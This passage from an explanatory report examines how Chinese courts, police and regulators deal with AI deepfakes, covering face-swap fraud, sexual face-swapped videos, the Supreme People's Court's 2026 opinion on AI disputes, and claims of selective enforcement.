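Fu, convicted in Nanjing, took less than a third as much as Wu's group but received more than twice the sentence. The AI Incident Database's *Purported Face‑Swap Technology Reportedly Used to Circumvent Financial Platform's Facial Recognition Security* dates his conviction to October 2024. His fraud of 15,996 yuan would normally bring no more than three years on its own. Fu had also bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition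 and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a machine-written summary. The court probably gave more weight to the data than to the money.

### When the supplier of a tool is liable

Someone who makes the fake face but never touches the victim's money can still commit a crime. If he plans the fraud with the fraudsters, he is an accomplice and his sentence depends on the sum they took. In a fraud the size of Guo's, he would face at least ten years in prison. If he only supplies software or technical help, knowing that others will use it for crime, prosecutors can charge him with aiding cybercrime, which carries up to three years.

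Suppliers naturally say they did not know what their customers were doing. Meng writes that investigators can infer knowledge from the price, the parties' business dealings and their messages. Wu would have had trouble claiming ignorance because he had advertised to fraud gangs, paid a cryptocurrency deposit to join their chat group and received a share of the takings. By contrast, a company that sells a face-swapping app to film editors must verify users and label content under the deep synthesis provisions, but breaking those rules does not make it an accomplice, even if one of its customers turns out to be a fraudster.

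Sellers of software that serves only to defeat identity checks are easier to prosecute, because they can point to few innocent uses. The Huangpu prosecutors questioned both men about how their software worked and what they knew. Zang said in 2023 that people who give technical help with face-swapping scams face penalties under the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, so a supplier may be punishable even where the criminal case is weak.

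Illegally selling photos or voice samples can itself be the crime of infringing citizens' personal information. The offence requires "serious" circumstances, and illegal gains of 5,000 yuan are enough to meet that requirement. In Guangzhou, sellers received prison sentences and fines for supplying data that buyers used to make fake face videos. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes the case as China's first civil public-interest lawsuit involving face recognition. Prosecutors can bring such lawsuits on behalf of the public when an offender has harmed many people.

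### Sexual face-swapping: the Hangzhou case

Prosecutors in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, brought both a criminal charge and a public-interest lawsuit against a man surnamed Yu, who put women's faces into pornographic videos. 海峡都市报 (2024) reports that Yu ran chat groups with up to 2,053 members and charged 198 to 398 yuan for entry. He also made videos to order, at 300 yuan for five minutes. His customers asked for celebrities and for people they knew, including a woman one of them secretly liked. Police found more than 1,200 videos and 1,600 images in his groups, and he had taken in over 60,000 yuan.

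In November 2023 the Xiaoshan District People's Court sentenced Yu to seven years and three months in prison and fined him 60,000 yuan for producing and spreading obscene material for profit. Police had found his groups in August 2022, before the deep synthesis provisions took effect, so the prosecution did not depend on those rules.

The obscenity charge also did not depend on whether the women had consented. A person who sells pornography made with willing performers commits the same offence. The charge could lead to a long sentence while leaving out most of what Yu had done to the people in his videos.

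In the civil case, which concerned their faces, Xiaoshan's prosecutors argued that Yu had put the personal information of an indefinite number of people at risk. They opened the case on 14 April 2023 and published a notice to see whether any other eligible body wished to sue. None did, so they filed the claim themselves on 9 June. The Hangzhou Internet Court heard it on 28 July and granted everything they had asked for, ordering Yu to delete the personal information, apologise publicly and pay 60,000 yuan towards public causes such as protecting personal data.

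This route spared the women from having to come forward, collect evidence and pay for a lawsuit, but it gave them no money. A woman who wanted compensation would have had to find out that the video existed and then sue Yu separately.

### What the Supreme People's Court settled in 2026

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, which made private lawsuits somewhat more predictable. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document* calls it the court's first policy document on the subject. Nearly all of the opinion's 24 articles are about civil law and procedure.

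In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered the operator of a face-swapping app to stop using two models' videos as templates, apologise to them and pay 3,500 yuan, China Daily reported in *Face-swapping app fined for infringements*. But Chinese courts sometimes reached different outcomes in AI cases, Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

Under Article 4 of the opinion, anyone who uses AI to create a recognisable digital version of a person and uses or publishes it without consent infringes that person's rights. Cloning a recognisable voice without consent is also an infringement. Whoever controls the fake also damages the depicted person's reputation if they make it behave badly or say false things that lower that person's standing.

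Under Article 7, a user who deliberately prompts an AI system to produce harmful content is liable for the damage. The service becomes liable if the victim notifies it and it doesn't take timely steps, such as blocking the prompts. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity, which could put off people who are already being humiliated online.

Many victims care more about fast action than damages, and Article 8 addresses this through injunctions. Si Yanli, a court official, gave the example of a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video. If she can show that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court may order the user to stop and the platform or AI service to intervene, China Youth Daily reported. The Civil Code already provided for such injunctions, and Meng notes that a victim can apply before filing a lawsuit. The opinion explains how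 courts should use them in AI cases. According to People's Court Daily, the opinion's drafters had in mind victims who struggled to prove their case, find somewhere to complain or afford a lawsuit.

The opinion also supports punitive damages for consumers defrauded by sellers who use AI to imitate celebrities. Buyers misled by a livestream like Xing's, which used an AI likeness of a Taiwanese politician, might therefore have a claim even though police gave Xing only an administrative penalty.

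The opinion states only general principles on crime. It says courts should severely punish people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes and be cautious about conduct that is part of genuine innovation. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told People's Court Daily that judges must also respect the rule that only the law can make an act a crime. These principles do not settle whether fooling a face check amounts to "controlling" a computer system.

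### Does China need a deepfake offence?

The argument for a separate offence is strongest where existing charges fit badly. The Hangzhou court convicted Yu of an offence unrelated to whose face he used. In Huangpu and Jiaozhou, officials chose different charges for much the same conduct, which makes the law harder to predict. The personal-information offence covers people who illegally obtain, sell or provide data, so it may not cover someone who fakes a video using a photo that its owner has made public.

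Zang and Meng both argue that a new offence would add little against deepfake fraud, because the existing fraud offence already covers a fake video call. Guo's case had an applicable offence but lacked a publicly identified suspect. The argument is convincing for fraud but less so for sexual fakes, where a victim may suffer serious harm without losing any property.

In *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制*, the criminal law scholar Liu Xianquan (2026) accepts that current civil and criminal law have had very limited effect against harmful deepfakes, but he would rather amend an existing offence. He proposes adding "illegal use" to the personal-information offence so that it covers people who misuse a public photo. He also wants the courts' interpretation of that offence to cover biometric data properly, and he calls for a graded system of responsibility for online services.

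Liu's approach has the advantage of targeting the misuse of a person's data, whichever technology the offender used. He stresses that a ban on deepfakes as such could catch satire and other legitimate expression. Supporters of a separate offence could object that a fake sexual video should not be classed as a personal information crime. Liu argues that making and spreading such a video can already be defamation, though he does not think it fits the offence of forcible indecency or insult.

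He would also exempt people from criminal liability if they spread a deepfake accepting that it might cause harm but not aiming to cause it. Police have been stricter about AI-written text. They punished Dong, for example, even though she believed her story was true.

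## Who is punished, and who is not?

Selective enforcement means deliberately applying a rule to some violators and not to comparable others. Chinese police are suspected of pursuing AI fakes that embarrass the state or hurt large companies and ignoring the rest. A few pairs of cases suggest this, but too little is known about any of them to rule out a more ordinary explanation.

### What would prove it

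A low number of cases would not prove that police enforce the rules selectively. China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), and no police force could check them all. Even if police chose cases at random, they would miss almost all offenders.

Proving unequal enforcement would require two people who did much the same thing with much the same effect, and an authority that knew about both but treated one far more harshly without a lawful reason. Many comparisons fail this test because Chinese law punishes some lies more harshly than others. For example, someone who invents a flood can be charged with false reporting under Article 291-1(2) of the Criminal Law, but someone who invents a bankruptcy cannot, whichever authority handles the case.

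Typical cases cannot show who escapes punishment, because police choose which of the people they punished to write about. They also do not publish how many violations they found, complaints they received or cases they dropped. The ministry's ten AI rumour cases of November 2026, carried by Xinhua, include no provider and no sexual deepfake, and police did not name any of the AI tools. Readers can infer less from these omissions than they could from a random sample, because the ministry compiled the list to warn people about rumours, and a sexual deepfake in a private chat group is not usually a rumour.

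The CAC also chooses which fakes to publicise. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* describes several viral AI fakes that the CAC publicised. One gave a false death rate for people born after 1980, another claimed Guangzhou had banned food delivery, and a third claimed a fruit vendor in Shandong faced a fine of 1.4 million yuan for having no licence. Two of the three are about harsh decisions by officials. Perhaps the CAC is especially sensitive to such stories, or perhaps they are the ones people share.

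### Users and providers

Zhang reported that police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of 2026 and took more than 30 enforcement actions against providers. The actions included warnings, orders to fix problems and shutdowns. In the same period, police dealt with more than 190 people for AI rumours. A critic could say that police punish six users for every provider, and that users risk detention while companies get a warning.

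The ratio is misleading, though. China has 602 million users of generative AI, so police punished about one in three million of them. There would have to be about 95 million providers for action against them to be as rare. But the 30 actions may have had little to do with fake news, because the ministry described its monitoring as a search for security risks in general.

Companies also answer to the CAC, which works outside the criminal law. The table lists the CAC's figures alongside those of the police. The 2023 figures come from China Daily's *Over 700,000 pieces of fake online content deleted* (2023), the short-video figures from Yicai Global (2026), and the figures for the first stage of the CAC's AI campaign from a CAC statement carried by 凤凰网. The second-stage figures come from OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary.

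| Period | Authority and subject | Companies and services | Users and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2023 | Police, all online rumours | About 8,000 penalties on platforms | Over 2,300 cases; over 21,000 accounts closed |
| January to June 2026 | Police, AI | Over 600 inspections, over 30 enforcement actions | Over 170 rumour cases, over 190 people |
| February 2026 | CAC, unlabelled AI content | Platforms ordered to step up checks | 13,421 accounts penalised |
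| January to May 2026 | CAC, short-video labels | 12 platforms told to test and improve their tools | Over 68,000 accounts penalised |
| April to early July 2026 | CAC, AI campaign, first stage | Over 14,000 AI products dealt with | Over 26,000 accounts dealt with |
| Second stage, by 1 September 2026 | CAC, harmful AI content | 2,400 apps removed or penalised | 49,000 accounts removed or penalised |

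The 2023 campaign is the strongest evidence that police also punish companies. In about 100 days, they issued more than three penalties to platforms for every rumour case they solved. But the campaign covered rumours of every kind, and the platforms had hosted the rumours rather than supplied an AI tool to write them. Many of the penalties may also have gone to a single platform.

The CAC's figures are harder to interpret because its "AI products" include websites, apps and AI agents, and "dealt with" could mean anything from a correction to removal. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls the February action the first major one disclosed since labels became compulsory. The published penalties in that action were against accounts, and the platforms had to carry them out.

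Platforms can satisfy the regulator by policing their users. In March the CAC said six large platforms had met their main duties on labelling short videos over the previous month. According to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), the platforms had removed more than 37,000 videos and suspended more than 3,400 accounts.

In April the CAC directly punished the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the video and image generator Jimeng AI, all owned by ByteDance, after finding that they had failed to label AI content properly. It summoned the companies, ordered corrections and issued warnings. It also penalised the individuals responsible, though Xinhua's report does not specify how. gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures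 on generative AI and the labelling measures as the rules they broke, but not the deep synthesis provisions.

Providers are punished, but less severely than the users whom police detain. That alone is not selective enforcement, because failing to label a clip is a different act from fabricating a report of a flood. The case against a named user is also simpler to prove. A fairer test would compare ByteDance's services with rivals that had the same failings, but the CAC has not published enough about the rivals to make that comparison possible.

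### Soldiers, celebrities and private victims

Chinese authorities closely protect the image of the army and the police. In June 2026 the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had posted AI-made military content. Some had mocked public figures linked to the military. Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026) says these included the defence ministry's spokesperson. Other accounts had shown people in uniform dancing provocatively or threatening to shoot the person filming them.

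Regulators penalised an account that showed a fake Chinese war correspondent "reporting from the front line", which hardly insults the army. This suggests that suppressing mockery was not their only aim. They also penalised an account that invented a pregnant woman whose husband had died on a military mission. The story invites sympathy for a soldier's family, but *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) adds that the woman complained online, so officials may have read it as criticism.

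Police responded similarly to a flattering use of their own image. A user in Guangxi surnamed Huang made fake interviews with AI-generated officers to promote a business. According to Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026), police said Huang had seriously undermined their credibility, and they imposed an administrative penalty. These cases suggest that officials object to almost any fake soldier or police officer. They have a practical reason to object to fake police, since fraudsters know that people obey someone in uniform.

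Celebrity cases offer a closer comparison. Police detained Xing, the livestream seller who used an AI likeness of the Taiwanese politician Cheng Li-wun. In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue complained that an account had copied her face and voice to sell goods to her fans. A friend's mother had bought the product. Hangzhou.com.cn's commentary *“含AI生成”不是免罪牌* (2026) reports that the account was gone but mentions no police penalty.

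Both sellers used a well-known person's face without permission to make money. Xing did so during Cheng's visit to the mainland, when a fake could have caused political embarrassment, and this may well explain Xing's harsher treatment. Other explanations are possible, since the Wu videos carried a small AI label, and the commentary appeared only days after her complaint, so police may have acted later. Still, of the pairs discussed here, this one most strongly supports the charge of selective enforcement.

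Companies have a different advantage, because their staff watch for fakes and their lawyers report them. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Lead to Legal Action Against Xiaomi Defamers* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes two people who received administrative detention and fines over fake crash videos after Xiaomi went to the police. They may be the two men in the ministry's August list who had faked car crashes with AI. Individuals often have to do this work alone. CCTV's *这些科普短视频里的“专家”，可能是假的！* (2026) reports that Zhao Yang, a Beijing eye doctor, learned from a patient that a video was using his identity to sell a supplement, and he sued the seller.

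Sexual deepfakes of private individuals sometimes bring heavier sentences than AI rumours. The Hangzhou man who sold face-swapped pornography received more than seven years in prison. In Hunan's first criminal verdict over AI rumours, in April 2026, a man surnamed Yang received six months for faking videos of a chemical plant accident and an armed robbery at a jewellery shop. 千龙网 reports that his offence was picking quarrels and provoking trouble.

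But the Hangzhou man ran a large business. Much less is known about what happens when someone makes one sexual video of a classmate and earns nothing from it. Police publish no count of such complaints, and there is no good public evidence that they refuse them more often than others. These cases may be missing from official lists because of indifference or because victims want privacy.

### State media and local government

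On 31 May 2025 a local government's social media account posted an AI video of the professor Wang Liqun giving fitness tips, without his consent. After a public outcry, the authorities cancelled the account, questioned the staff responsible and cut ties with outside partners, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Impersonation of Professor Wang Liqun by Local Government* (2025). No police penalty is publicly known. The staff were treated more mildly than Xing, but they were not selling anything, and fitness tips are unlikely to disturb public order.

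State media have also broadcast probable fakes. The state broadcaster CCTV aired and distributed a video of a paraglider, Peng Yujiang, high in the clouds with ice on his face (CP24, 2025). The digital security firm GetReal was "fairly confident" that the first five seconds contained AI images. The video did not obviously favour the state, and other news providers also distributed it, so CCTV probably made an ordinary editorial mistake.

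A local station in Inner Mongolia made a similar mistake in February 2026. After a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed and killed five people, the station used a viral clip that supposedly showed the collapse. Annie Lab's fact-check *False* (2026) concluded that someone had probably generated the clip from a photo of the construction. The station deleted its post, and no penalty is publicly known.

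The station's case is closer to Dong's than to Ma's. Ma, who faced criminal compulsory measures for making the fake video of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge, invented a disaster, while the station illustrated a real one with footage it may have believed was genuine. Police punished Dong for publishing a chatbot's false story about a knife attack, even though she had believed it. If carelessness is enough to punish an individual, it's hard to see why a news organisation with editors should be held to a lower standard. A defender of the police could reply that the knife attack never happened, whereas the bridge collapse the station reported did.

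Some cases involve no danger, state institution or company. In September 2026 a blogger in Changzhou posted an AI-altered video of a van taking a daughter to a famous university. The van's number plate ended in 985, also the name of a group of elite universities. Police warned that serious cases of this kind could bring legal liability, but 千龙网 mentions no penalty for the blogger. By contrast, Newswav's *Two men detained in China* reports that police detained two men over a false claim, apparently accompanied by an AI-made image, that male pandas in Chengdu had mated.

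Neither hoax would cause public panic. A critic could see the panda case as censorship of a joke about homosexuality, although the official statement did not mention the animals' sexuality and described the matter as fabricated news. Differences between local police forces or in how far the hoaxes spread could also explain the different outcomes. The panda detentions are hard to justify as a response to public danger, but two cases are not enough to show a policy.

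Political aims are easier to see in the CAC's campaigns. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) describes a campaign before the 2026 Spring Festival that targeted both AI misuse and the malicious incitement of "negative sentiments". The campaign also covered content that stirred up fear of marriage or having children (AFP, *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content*, 2026), which need not involve any false claim.

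### True stories and real footage

Donald Clarke, the specialist in Chinese law who commented on the Gansu case, told The China Project that officials had used the charge of picking quarrels against many kinds of unwelcome online speech. "It could be true news," he said, or a critical opinion about the country's leaders. This is a more serious problem than uneven punishment of liars, because it means people who tell the truth can face the same charge.

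Clarke was speaking about the offence in general and gave no example involving AI. The 2013 judicial interpretation that extends the offence to online rumours requires fabricated information, so accurate news should fall outside it, but Clarke's point is that this limit has not always been followed in practice. The risk of being punished for sharing accurate news is greatest just after a disaster, when officials may not yet have published anything. The China Project noted that after a deadly fire at a Beijing hospital in April 2023, censors removed posts quickly while state-approved news outlets took hours to report the fire.

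Officials can now dismiss an embarrassing video by calling it AI-generated. There is no confirmed case of Chinese officials doing this to real footage, but in several cases they have published little that would let anyone check their claim.

In October 2026, officials in Burqin county, Xinjiang, said that videos of tourists feeding brown bears at the Kanas scenic area were AI-made, and they referred the matter to the police. They had checked with the scenic area, whose staff said that patrols, infrared cameras and drones had not recorded bears in places used by people, 凤凰网 reported. None of that evidence came from the videos themselves. The officials may well be right, but the scenic area had an obvious interest in denying that its visitors fed bears.

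TRT World's *Chinese police detain woman over fake AI-generated video of Shanghai road collapse* describes a more serious case, in which police placed a 49-year-old woman surnamed Luo in administrative detention. Police said they had verified that her claim of a partial collapse at a metro construction site was false. State media said the video was AI-made, but TRT World does not report how anyone established this.

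Officials can do better than this. Changzhou police checked the registration records for the university van and found that its plate did not exist. Viewers had already noticed the plate change from 985 to 995 in the last two seconds of the video. Technical tests are also available. CCTV took a suspicious video of a supposed traffic police officer to a state research institute, whose software put the probability of AI generation at 96%. A detection score can be wrong, but it gives an accused person something to challenge.

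A user surnamed Tang did challenge such a decision, but it was made by a platform, not the police. The platform had classified something Tang wrote as unlabelled AI text, hidden it and barred Tang from posting for a day. In court, the platform said that software and human reviewers had both reached that conclusion, and that trade secrets excused it from explaining how. In a judgment published in November 2026, the Beijing Internet Court disagreed and ordered the platform to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. According to the court's own case summary, nobody could reasonably expect drafts of a text written on the spot, and the platform had to explain its decision because it controlled the evidence.

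The court found that the platform had not justified the penalty, but it did not establish that Tang wrote the text unaided. The CAC's totals of penalised accounts therefore probably include some belonging to people who broke no rule. Disputes at that court over platform penalties of all kinds rose from 311 cases in 2024 to 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to China National Radio (2026).

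In a Yangzhou case over a drifting video, which Xinhua reported in August, police treated a false accusation of AI use as a rumour. The victim was a company. If an official wrongly dismissed a resident's real footage as AI-made, equal treatment would require some penalty for the official. No such case is publicly known, so it isn't clear whether police would impose one.

### Fakes from abroad

Chinese police can do little about a foreign company or a person in another country. When Hong, who ran a media company in Guangdong, used ChatGPT to make up a news story about a train crash in Gansu, police could detain him but had no practical way to punish OpenAI.

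The same limit affects political fakes. In May 2026 a video on overseas social media appeared to show Chinese authorities demolishing a Tibetan temple and expelling its monks. *Behind Deepfakes* (2026), an article on tibetol.cn, a Chinese site about Tibet, reports that the independent news agency AFP found that OpenAI's Sora 2 had generated the entire video. This finding supported the Chinese account that the footage was false. tibetol.cn (2026) had rebutted the video by quoting sceptical internet users and citing China's rules on religious sites. No penalty for the video's maker is publicly known.

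A fake that favoured China also seems to have gone unpunished. In February 2023 the research firm Graphika reported on AI-generated newsreaders for a fictitious outlet called Wolf News, whose videos appeared to promote the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. Graphika attributed the videos to "state-aligned" actors (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

Graphika did not identify the people who made the videos or show that they worked in China. If they were abroad, police would have had as much difficulty reaching them as reaching the maker of the temple video. The case therefore does not prove that Beijing tolerates deepfakes aimed at foreign audiences as long as they help its cause, though critics could draw that conclusion.

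Fraud gangs abroad do much more harm to ordinary people, but their members are difficult to arrest, so police try to interrupt the fraud while it is happening. Zhang reports that they look for warning signs such as video requests from overseas, repeated video calls from strangers and silent calls that may be recording a voice, and then send local officers to warn the intended victim. Even when this works, the gang's members may go unpunished, whereas a user inside China who invents a story about the gang can be punished within days. In June 2026, police in Chongqing penalised a man surnamed Yu, whose account they could trace, for stitching unrelated clips into videos of supposed scam compounds in Myanmar.
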